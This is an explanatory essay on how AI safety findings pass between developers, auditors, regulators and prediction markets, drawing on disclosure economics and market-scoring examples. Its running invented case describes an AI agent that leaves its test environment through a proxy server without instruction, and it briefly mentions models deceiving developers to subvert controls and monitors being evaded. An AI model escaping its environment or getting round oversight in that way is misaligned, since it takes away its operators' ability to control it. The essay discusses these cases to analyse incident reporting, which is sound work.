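# How safety information moves between AI developers, auditors and regulators: prices, intermediaries and direct reports

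## What has to be passed on, and by which three routes

Developers, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, learn things about the dangers of those models that almost nobody else knows. So do the outside testers and contractors they hire, the firms that build products on the models, and the people those products harm. A safety finding is anything one of these parties learns about a danger of an AI system. Those who could act on it, such as a rival whose model has the same fault or an agency with legal powers, often never hear of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and companies along the supply chain share too little with each other to show which risks are most likely or most serious.

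In an invented case, a tester at a developer called Alder gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) a programming job inside a closed test environment. Its only opening is a proxy server through which the agent may download approved software packages. The next morning, the tester reads the logs and sees that the agent used the proxy to reach an outside website, which nobody had asked it to do. This caused no harm. She closes the opening and sends her manager a note. Five weeks earlier, a contractor at a rival called Birch had watched Birch's agent do the same thing through the same make of proxy, but his contract forbids him to talk about it. The national regulator doesn't know about either event.

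Each sighting on its own looks like a badly configured server. Someone who could compare them might suspect a fault in proxy software that other companies also run, or a tendency in agents trained this way to look for exits, but nobody is in a position to make that comparison.

### Hayek's problem, and where a danger differs from tin

The economist Hayek (1945) described the general form of this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central planning. A planner with all the facts could compute the best use of a society's resources, but the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among many people. Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a steamer leaving port half empty. Statistics leave it out because compiling them means lumping together things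 that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises and users economise, most of them without learning which happened. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause does not matter to them. The price passes on only the most essential information, which for a buyer of tin is how scarce it has become.

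How to respond to a danger depends heavily on its cause. A manufacturer who sees that tin has become more expensive can simply use less of it, without knowing why the price rose. An engineer at Birch who learns only that AI agents have become riskier cannot tell whether to patch a server, retrain a model or switch something off. Safety information can also be more harmful to publish than the price of tin, because a description of how an agent got out of its environment may help attackers as well as defenders.

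Hayek's shipper earns his living by acting on what he knows about half-empty steamers, and his trading moves prices as a by-product, but Alder's tester has nothing to sell. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) applies Hayek's argument to software companies. It argues that budgets and performance targets partly replace prices in conveying knowledge about efficiency, but that nothing does this for knowledge of harms. For example, when a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they have asked for its deletion, no price rises, and no cost appears until the harm has happened outside the company. The programmer may see only a trade-off between storage and speed, so an instruction to report anything with ethical implications assumes the knowledge that the reports are supposed to gather. Even when an engineer does speak up, colleagues trust her about the code but discount her views on its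 consequences. Gogoll's argument is conceptual and concerns software ethics in general, but it fits Alder well enough. A tester who files the event under "server settings" has hidden nothing, but still hasn't told anyone that an agent left its environment.

Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge. Some safety findings are close to general rules, such as the finding that a certain kind of prompt defeats the safeguards of most models, and an expert agency could keep a file of them. Others are particular to a time and place, such as the gap in the settings of Alder's proxy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises this as a problem for legislatures, which would need both kinds of knowledge to write good AI law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a "many-hands problem" in which no participant, companies included, has a complete view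 of the risks. It adds that third-party suppliers of the tools that agents use often fall outside the main categories of the European Union's AI Act. The maker of the proxy could be such a supplier.

### Five kinds of finding

Findings differ in who comes across them and who needs them. The last column below is a rule of thumb based on who has access to what.

| Kind of finding | What someone has learned | Who usually learns of it first |
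|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaw | A way to make the system misbehave, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) | Outside researchers, users and attackers, or the developer's own testers |
| Dangerous capability | The model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as help to make a biological weapon | The developer's evaluation staff, often before release |
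| Weak safeguard | A protection works less well than its owner believes | The developer's security staff, or an assessor with inside access |
| Incident | The system has caused harm or breached its operator's control | The company running the system, or the people harmed |
| Near miss | An event caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one | Whoever reads the logs |

Automated monitors catch many incidents, but far from all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Production incidents include more than safety incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide. A company may not detect harm that is spread thinly over many people, in which case it comes to light only if they complain to someone.

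The line between an incident and a near miss is unsettled, and legal duties depend on where it is drawn. Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers, under certain conditions, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. Alder's agent neither injured nor deceived anyone, so it would probably fall outside both definitions. Measured by harm, the event is a near miss. It is also a control incident, meaning an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their arrangements, accordingly treats coverage of near misses as a separate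 criterion from the existence of a reporting channel or a legal duty to report.

A single event can yield several findings. Alder's log records a near miss, but it also shows a flaw in the proxy, a monitor that raised no alarm overnight, and an agent able to escape. The proxy's maker needs to know only about the flaw.

### Hard and soft information

How well a finding can be passed on depends partly on whether the receiver can check it. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, calls information soft when only the person who produced it can directly verify it. His example is a loan officer who believes, from long acquaintance, that the president of a small company is honest and prudent. The officer has no document that would prove this to head office. A mortgage application based on several years of tax returns is hard information, because anyone can read the returns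 and reach the same figure.

Alder's log is hard information because an engineer elsewhere could repeat the requests and see whether the proxy lets them through. After reading hundreds of such logs, the tester formed the impression that the agent was looking for a way out. That impression is soft information, but it may be more important than the log.

Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, treat hard and soft information as the ends of a continuum and describe how soft information gets hardened. In the nineteenth-century United States, merchants began selling to distant customers they had never met. Credit agencies gathered facts and rumours from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and condensed them into two scores, one for a customer's wealth and one for their ability and willingness to repay. A distant merchant could then decide using the scores, but he lost the context behind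 them, and a score works only if sender and receiver understand it in the same way. The same would be true if Alder's tester rated her worry as three out of five on a form.

### The three routes

A price can reflect a finding if someone who knows it trades on it, or if an insurer learns enough to charge more for the risk. The simplest example is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if any developer confirms by December that an agent left its test environment, and it trades at 10 cents. Alder's tester puts the chance at 40%, so she expects to gain 30 cents on each contract she buys. Her buying pushes the price up. A regulator watching the market can see that somebody has become more worried, but not who it is, which company is involved or what happened. Share prices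 and insurance premiums are less direct, because they reflect a danger only to the extent that investors or insurers expect it to cost the company money.

An intermediary is a third party that receives findings, checks or combines them, and passes on some or all of the result. The old credit agencies were intermediaries. In AI safety, an intermediary can be a coordinator, which takes in reports of flaws, tells those who can fix them and times publication. It can also be a confidential reporting body, or an auditor who inspects the company on site. If Alder's tester and Birch's contractor both wrote to the same body, its staff could notice the match and warn the proxy's maker without naming either company. This works only if senders trust the intermediary to protect them and receivers trust that it has checked what it passes on.

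A direct report goes from the company or person holding the finding to a public authority. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports this route by citing fields where governments already collect reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses. A similar system for AI, with reports from developers and users, would narrow the gap between what industry and government know and help them coordinate their response. An authority may also have legal powers that no market or private body has, but it needs people who can understand the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists technical competence and information security among the things a government recipient must have.

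Some safety information is passed on voluntarily and some under compulsion, and the route alone does not show which. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the clearest account of this distinction. It describes information sharing as continuous, running in several directions and dependent on trust. Incident reporting begins with a defined event and generally runs one way, from company to authority, usually because a law requires it. A developer that voluntarily briefs an agency is therefore sharing information, even though the route is a direct report. The Forum's members also share findings under a voluntary agreement, with the Forum as intermediary.

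The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. It argues that broad legal triggers would overwhelm the authorities with reports, and that companies will tell each other less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. Its members would bear that duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Sidhu and colleagues, by contrast, cite a proposal for mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, and an argument that harms which look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate. The invented case partly supports both sides. Under a voluntary scheme, others would hear about Alder's agent only if Alder chose to mention it. A compulsory report would reach the regulator, but Birch would not hear about it unless the regulator had some way to pass warnings on.

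### Five tests of a channel

Any of these routes can fail at several points, and five questions cover the main ones.

1. Does the channel reward finding the problem? Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Stein's model of a bank contains a related effect. A loan officer whose superiors make the decisions does less research when his information is soft, because he cannot convince them with it, and may do more when it is hard. Alder's tester is no loan officer, but she too has less reason to look closely if nobody can act on her impressions.

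2. Does it make the report truthful? In the same model, managers who want more money for their projects always describe the projects as good, and head office learns to ignore them. A receiver can check hard information. Soft information needs some penalty for getting it wrong, such as a trader's losses or legal sanctions for deliberate misreporting.

3. Does the finding arrive in time? Birch's contractor was five weeks ahead of Alder's tester, long enough to have closed the opening. Haste has its own cost, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of the cause will produce unreliable reports. Evidence also disappears while people wait: *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many developers and deployers do not keep interaction logs for long, because of storage costs or privacy policies.

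4. Does it carry enough detail to fix the cause? Birch's engineers would need the proxy's version and the requests that got through. Official forms differ in how much they ask for at the start. The European Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, asks for a likely cause and leaves the definitive one to the final report, whereas the OECD's framework seeks a fuller account of causes from the outset.

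5. Does it keep dangerous detail from those who would misuse it? An outsider may intercept a report, and an intended recipient may abuse it. Kolt and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions, so that rival developers would learn what hazardous use someone had observed but not the model's architecture or training methods. That protects trade secrets better than it protects against attack. The requests that Birch needs in order to close its proxy are the same ones that an attacker would need to get through somebody else's, and for those the channel has to control who reads them at all.

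## Why developers withhold findings

Once the tester's note reaches her manager, Alder decides whether to tell anyone outside the company about the agent and the proxy. According to a well-known argument in economics, a company will publish even a bad finding without a law requiring it, because silence would look worse. For AI developers, this argument fails for several reasons, and each suggests a way to get more findings disclosed.

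### Why silence ought to give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can't look inside before they pay, but they know that the seller has counted the apples. He can't get away with lying about the number, because anyone can count them afterwards, but he can leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely. A seller with three apples in the box could truthfully write "at least three" and charge more, so buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box marked "at least six" contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller foresees this and labels each box with its true number.

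Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker does best by assuming that anything missing is bad. One of Milgrom's examples is a regulated firm choosing what to show its regulator.

Suppose every AI developer has run the same test and has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Customers and regulators treat a developer better the higher they believe its score to be. If nobody publishes, they assume every developer has the average score, 0.5. A developer that scored 0.8 would then be better off publishing, as would every other developer above 0.5. Once those developers publish, the remaining scores are between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders assume that any developer that hasn't published scored 0.25. Developers above 0.25 then publish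 too, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125, and this continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

It works only if several things are true together:

- outsiders can check what a developer publishes, so lying doesn't pay;
- publishing costs the developer nothing;
- outsiders know that the developer has a result;
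- outsiders can take in everything it might publish;
- outsiders draw the sceptical conclusion from silence, and the developer cares what they conclude.

The requirement that outsiders can check a finding already excludes soft information, such as the tester's impression of Alder's agent.

Milgrom noted that his result also requires the buyer to be able to verify both the product facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered limited attention. If a salesman has many pieces of data and the buyer can absorb only a few, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently) where the salesman shows the most favourable few and the buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one shown. A developer is in a similar position if it has 200 test results and its readers will look at only 20. Those readers can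 be suitably suspicious and still not learn which of the other 180 results should worry them.

Grossman noted a further difficulty. A buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask about them and draw conclusions if the seller refuses to answer. But a house can have so many defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask, and certifying that each possible one is absent would cost the seller far too much. He thought laws requiring sellers to disclose known defects were presumably meant for such cases. An AI model is much more like the house than the box of apples. For example, no customer of Alder's would think to ask about the settings of a proxy server in a test environment.

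### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is a result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its later earnings. He argued that outsiders often don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

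The size of the effect is easy to compute for the safety scores. Lichtig and Weksler (2022), in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games*, state the general condition, and what follows applies it to scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let q be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that a developer has tested its model. Let x be the score they assign to a silent developer. A developer that has tested will publish any result above x and hide any result below it. The silent developers are then of two sorts:

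- those that have not tested, a share 1 − q of all developers, with an average score of 1/2;
- those that have tested and are hiding a result below x, a share qx of all developers, with an average score of x/2.

Outsiders are right on average, so x must equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

x = [(1 − q)·(1/2) + qx·(x/2)] / [(1 − q) + qx]

Multiplying out gives qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

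x = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability that the developer has tested (q) | Results below this stay hidden (x) | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Even when outsiders are 90% sure that a developer has tested its model, the developer can hide roughly the worst quarter of possible scores. About two-thirds of the developers that stay silent are then hiding a result, and outsiders treat their models as if they scored 0.24 when the true average is 0.12. The other third haven't tested. Outsiders also treat their models as if they scored 0.24, although the true average is 0.5, because these developers can't prove that they haven't tested.

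As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and unravelling returns. Outsiders can therefore force a result out with proof that the test took place, which an auditor, for example, could supply without revealing the score. The proof would have to cover every test, because a developer that ran ten and had to prove the existence of only one could choose which. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studies a version in which investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the threshold below which the firm keeps quiet.

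This helps more with planned tests than with surprises. Outsiders expect a developer to check before release whether its model can help make a biological weapon, and they can ask for the result, but they don't expect a log showing that an agent went through a proxy one night. When q is close to zero, x is close to 0.5 in the formula, so outsiders treat a silent developer as average and Alder loses almost nothing by withholding its near miss.

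### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A law requiring developers to publish what they find could reduce withholding, but it could also lead them to investigate less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models this problem. If the amount that firms know were fixed, compulsory disclosure would clearly be better, since the information is valuable to consumers. But firms choose how much to find out, and they find out more when they may keep quiet about unfavourable results. In the model, this effect can be strong enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

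Suppose q = 0.5 and a developer is free to stay silent. If it doesn't test, outsiders treat it as x = 0.41. If it tests, it publishes any higher score and hides any lower one, so its average gain before the cost of the test is (1 − x)²/2, or about 0.17. Now suppose a law makes everyone publish every result, and penalties are heavy enough that everyone obeys. Outsiders then know that a silent developer has not tested, so they treat it as 0.5. If it does test, its score will also be 0.5 on average. Testing therefore brings no expected gain, and a developer that cares only about its standing with outsiders will not pay for it.

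Lichtig and Weksler's results support a similar conclusion about the quality of tests. In one application, a sender privately picks a test and then decides whether to show the result. If the available tests can be ranked by how informative they are, the sender picks the most informative one, which is attractive because the sender can withhold a bad result.

A real developer also tests to find faults while it can still fix them, and a calculation that counts only the effect on the developer's standing leaves out that motive.

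 The effect on testing is therefore weaker than these numbers imply, though probably not zero.

By contrast, Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds compulsory disclosure desirable for sellers. Only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. He distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from foreknowledge, which only changes who pays what, and finds that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary. Since developers are sellers, this supports a duty to publish. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as developers surely do.

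Firms' willingness to disclose also depends on the liability rule. In an earlier version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found the same deterrent effect where firms pay only for harm caused by negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays whether or not it was careless, firms don't mind revealing risks, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This gives little reassurance about a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns.

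These arguments are theoretical, and none of them measures how AI developers respond. The best reply to the worry is that a law can require testing as well as disclosure. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send the state quarterly summaries. Such a duty removes the option of not testing, and it removes the cover that Dye described because everyone knows that an assessment exists. But a law can't guarantee effort or make a company notice a near miss. A developer that must both test and report has a reason to prefer a weak test, so someone else may need to choose or run it.

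### Good reasons for secrecy and self-serving ones

A developer may have reason to withhold a result even when everyone knows it has one. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, considers a company that faces a fixed cost c if it publishes, such as the loss of a trade secret. The company publishes only if its score is at least c higher than what it would earn by staying silent. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, results below 2c stay hidden, so a cost of 0.1 hides the bottom fifth. Proof that a test took place doesn't help here, because outsiders already know that it did.

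The drawbacks of disclosure are easiest to see with models that developers use inside their own companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do privileged work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Outsiders see little of this work, although a compromised model could put exploitable flaws into code or spoil its successors' training data. The paper sorts what developers should disclose into four categories (capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance) and sets out the objections to each.

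Developers withhold some findings because rivals could use them. The share of computing power that a company gives to its internal models reveals its research strategy, and news of a sudden increase could push competitors to speed up. A description of how the company uses those models could expose a valuable way of working. Developers also worry that disclosure could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. A developer can usually describe its training methods without exposing a weakness, but the details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. Finally, a company may withhold findings that would make it look bad, such as evidence that its models work for long periods with little human oversight.

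Liability is another reason to withhold findings, though it can also encourage disclosure. A published finding can be evidence in court of what the company knew. But Grossman pointed out that under a broad duty to disclose, buyers can also sue a seller over what it left out and search its records for evidence. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and readers struggle to find what matters. Smith notes that managers reveal bad news more often than the standard models predict. They may fear lawsuits over late disclosure or want a reputation for candour.

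One way to judge these reasons is to ask whether the developer fears misuse of the finding or its proper use. For example, a developer with a weak monitor might fear that an attacker will exploit the weakness, which is misuse, or that a regulator will order a repair, which is proper use. Fear of misuse justifies limiting who reads a finding, but it rarely justifies telling nobody.

| Reason | What the developer fears | Would a confidential report to a regulator help? |
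|---|---|---|
| Security | Attackers learn how to get past a safeguard | Yes, if the regulator can protect the file |
| Trade secrets | Rivals copy a method or learn of an unreleased model | Mostly |
| Racing | Rivals see faster internal progress and hurry | Mostly |
| Reputation | People learn that the company's practices are poor | Only in part, since the regulator still learns it |
| Liability | Injured people use the finding in court | Not reliably, since a court may obtain the report |

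Charnock and colleagues reach similar remedies by going through the categories one at a time. They suggest summaries for the public, fuller detail for regulators and trusted assessors, and a delay before publication where timing is sensitive. Reports would follow any significant change in internal use, or come every 90 days if that is sooner. For developers that find the whole list too much, the paper picks out four items to start with:

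- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones;
- which safety measures it has in place;
- what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

Charnock and colleagues concede that the remedies work less well for reputation, because confidentiality limits public damage but cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. They answer that finding problems early is in a developer's own interest, which is true, but it is much less obvious that reporting them is in its interest too. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for the concern that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own governance too closely.

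If some developers withhold results because they would help attackers, others can give the same reason for withholding results that are merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so someone with access to the finding has to check the explanation. This is Dye's problem again, except that developers with embarrassing results hide among those with real security concerns rather than among those that have not tested.

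### What developers have committed to in writing

Withheld findings are hard to measure directly, but researchers can measure what developers promise to do and reveal. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks are published policies on how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons so that others can check it.

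Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by making commitments that at least one competitor has already made. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices added up to 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

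These scores measure written commitments. A company may do more or less than it promises, so a low score doesn't prove that it is hiding a finding. The scores also involve judgement, and a young industry could reasonably fall short of standards that aviation took decades to develop. But written commitments directly affect Dye's q. If a company states in its framework which test it will run and when, outsiders know that a result should exist and can ask for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

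A vague framework gives outsiders little to check a developer's claims against, which weakens one of Charnock and colleagues' more hopeful arguments. They think that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports on internal models, partly because SB 53 makes developers publish a framework that others can later use to check their claims. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Where a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

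## Prediction markets on safety questions

When a developer withholds a finding, staff who know about it could still profit by trading on it in a prediction market. For example, Alder's tester could buy the contract that pays one dollar if an escape is confirmed. It trades at 10 cents, and she thinks it has a 40% chance of paying out.

### How a trade moves the price

A trader can buy only if somebody sells. The economist Robin Hanson removed this obstacle with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts every order. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) points out that this suits markets with few participants who don't trade daily, and lists Ford, Google, General Electric and Chevron among the companies that have used it.

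Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule works out the price from the numbers of Yes contracts (Y) and No contracts (N) that traders hold:

price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The sponsor of the market chooses b, the liquidity. The higher it is, the more contracts a trader has to buy to move the price. To raise the price from p to r, she needs

contracts = b · ln[ r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r)) ]

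and pays

cost = b · ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − r) ]

With b = 100, the tester raises the price from 10% to 40% by buying about 179 contracts (100 · ln 6) for about $40.50 (100 · ln 1.5). She thinks they are worth nearly $72 (0.4 × 179), so she expects a profit of about $31, or about 17 cents a contract. She expects the full 30 cents of profit only on the first contract, because each purchase raises the price of the next. She stops when the price matches her 40% estimate, because another contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth.

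If a developer confirms an escape, the tester gains about $139 at the sponsor's expense. Otherwise the sponsor keeps her $40.50. By her estimate, the sponsor loses $31 on average, in effect the price of her information. If another trader then raises the price from 40% to 70% and the contract pays out, he gains $56. However many people trade, the sponsor can't lose more than 100 · ln 10, or about $230, because it pays each trader only for his or her own change to the price.

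An expected gain of $31 is a poor reward for risking a job. With b = 10,000, the tester would expect to gain about $3,100, but she would have to stake over $4,000 of her own money, and the sponsor could lose $23,000. The sponsor would get a more accurate estimate of the probability, whereas paying for a report of a flaw would also tell it what the flaw is.

### When prices combine what people know

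A market is more useful when several people each know part of the answer. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gives a simple example. Three traders each know the answer to a different yes-or-no question, and a contract pays if at least two of the answers are yes. All three answers are yes, but each trader starts out knowing only one. Given her yes, the first trader calculates a 75% chance of a payout and moves the price to 75%. She would have moved it to 25% if her answer were no, so the second trader can infer her answer from the price. His answer is also yes, so he knows the contract will pay and moves the price to 100%.

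Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that if a contract is "separable", trading combines the traders' knowledge and brings the price to the contract's true value in every equilibrium, whatever the starting price. A contract is not separable if, for some starting beliefs, all the traders could agree on its expected value while its true value was still uncertain. Nobody would then see a profit in trading, so the price would stay where it was. The theorem assumes that traders are rational, that they can trade indefinitely, and that their combined knowledge would settle the question.

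Even a simple safety question can fail the condition. Suppose an agent can escape if the proxy and the agent's tools are both old versions or both new ones, but not otherwise. A network engineer knows which version the proxy is, a colleague knows which version the tools are, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each of them puts the chance of an escape at 50%, whichever version they have seen. The price therefore stays at 50%, even though the two could work out the answer by telling each other what they know.

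Market designers rarely know what each trader knows, so Galanis and Mikhalishchev ask which contracts work regardless of who trades. Very few do unless traders can buy more information. One contract that works without such purchases pays one amount in a single, fully specified state of the world and another amount in every other state. If information is cheap enough, contracts with a different payoff in every state work too. But a contract that pays one amount in two states and a higher amount in two others can fail even when information costs almost nothing. Most yes-or-no questions about AI safety fit this last description because each answer covers several states. An agent, for example, can escape in several ways and can fail to escape in several ways.

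In the model, cheaper information still favours markets over opinion polls. A poll that averages the traders' views improves gradually as information gets cheaper, while a market can suddenly start combining their knowledge successfully.

### Reasons to stay out, or to trade dishonestly

Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to gather. If they did, someone who had paid for research would earn no more than someone who just read the price, so nobody would pay for research. This problem matters little for Alder's tester, who came across her finding on the job, but more for an outside researcher deciding whether to spend two months probing a model.

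Uninformed people also have a reason to stay away. Under the no-trade theorem that Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982, people who share the same starting beliefs and have no motive to trade except private information shouldn't trade, because anyone eager to sell you a contract probably knows that it is worth less than you think. Hanson's sponsor overcomes this by being willing to lose money. On a commercial platform, the losses have to come from other bettors, and few of them bet on AI safety.

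The platform Kalshi opened a contract in December 2024 on whether xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons before 2027. A copy of its page on Longterm Wiki, stored in April 2026, shows total trading of $27,258. Solflare's listing of the same contract, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, gave a 13% chance in June. By contrast, a contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing had drawn $6 million by late October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. The market on pauses is so small that an insider can't win much, and a careless bet of a few hundred dollars may move its price.

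Someone may also want the price to be wrong. Under the scoring rule with b = 100, Alder could push the price back from 40% to 10%. If the true chance is 40%, Alder would lose $31 on average, the amount the tester expected to gain. Even at b = 10,000, it would lose only about $3,100. The tester could then buy again and profit a second time, so in theory a manipulator pays the people who know better. In practice, the tester would need money and persistence. Galanis cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shifted the prices of 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

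Some traders can bring about the event they bet on. Kalshi has suspended three candidates for the US Congress for betting on their own races, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). An Alder engineer who held Yes contracts could leave the proxy open. A more likely problem is a manager who holds No contracts and puts off confirming the escape until January.

That manager has power because of how the contract settles. The tester already knows that an agent left its environment, so her 40% is her estimate of the chance that some developer will admit to such an event by December. The price therefore depends on both how candid developers are and how dangerous their agents are, and it would be lower in a more secretive industry. A contract needs a public fact to settle on, but many safety findings never become public.

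### Markets inside companies, and markets with AI traders

Companies have had some success forecasting their own affairs with markets in which their employees trade. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) analysed such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company. The markets' forecasts had mean squared errors up to 25% lower than those of the companies' experts, even though few people traded and the rewards were small. Google's markets were biased towards optimism. These markets mostly concerned ordinary business matters such as sales, and an optimistic bias would do more harm in a market about dangers.

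Laboratory evidence suggests that market prices reflect only part of what traders know privately. Page and Siemroth examined 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

In January 2026, Galanis tested whether AI agents could do better. He gave three agents £1,000 each and had them take turns trading a contract on a company's profits, under the scoring rule above and with the same liquidity of 100. Each agent privately received the answers to one or two of three questions about the company's sales. He ran 3,500 markets, using eight language models in twelve teams, and varied how hard it was to work out what the other traders knew. Every contract was separable, so the theory predicted success at every level of difficulty.

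In the easiest version, the contract pays if at least two answers are yes. In the hardest, it pays if exactly two are yes, and each trader sees the other two traders' answers but not their own. All three answers are in fact yes, so the contract is worthless. The first trader sees two yeses but doesn't know her own answer, so she should set the price at 50%. The second trader also sees two yeses and should leave the price there. The third can then work out that his own answer is yes, because if it were no, the second trader would have known the outcome and moved the price.

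The typical market was almost perfectly accurate in the two easier versions. The median market probability of the correct outcome was about 73% in the third version and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than chance. Letting the agents trade for longer, letting them post public comments, or telling them to plan ahead made no detectable difference on average. Galanis notes that people also struggle with puzzles that require more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

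He repeated the test in April 2026 with teams built from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 576 markets. The table gives the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the contract's true value.

| What makes the contract pay | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: at least two yeses | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium: three yeses, but the last trader has a no | 86.8% | 100% |
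| Hard: three yeses, and all three traders have one | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard: exactly two yeses, and each trader sees the others' answers | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the newer models made fewer confident mistakes than the full set of January teams. The share of markets that ended at near-certainty on the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while the share ending near 50% rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A price of 50% is safer for a regulator than a confident error, but the regulator can't distinguish it from the price in a market where nobody knows anything. Later models may reason further. The experiment was easier than real life because the traders knew how the information had been shared out and were certain to learn the result.

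### The bets on OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) summarises WIRED's report of the dismissal. The dismissal followed an internal investigation, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that company policy forbids such trading. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently updated its policy to ban these bets explicitly. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and found that few had explicit rules on the subject.

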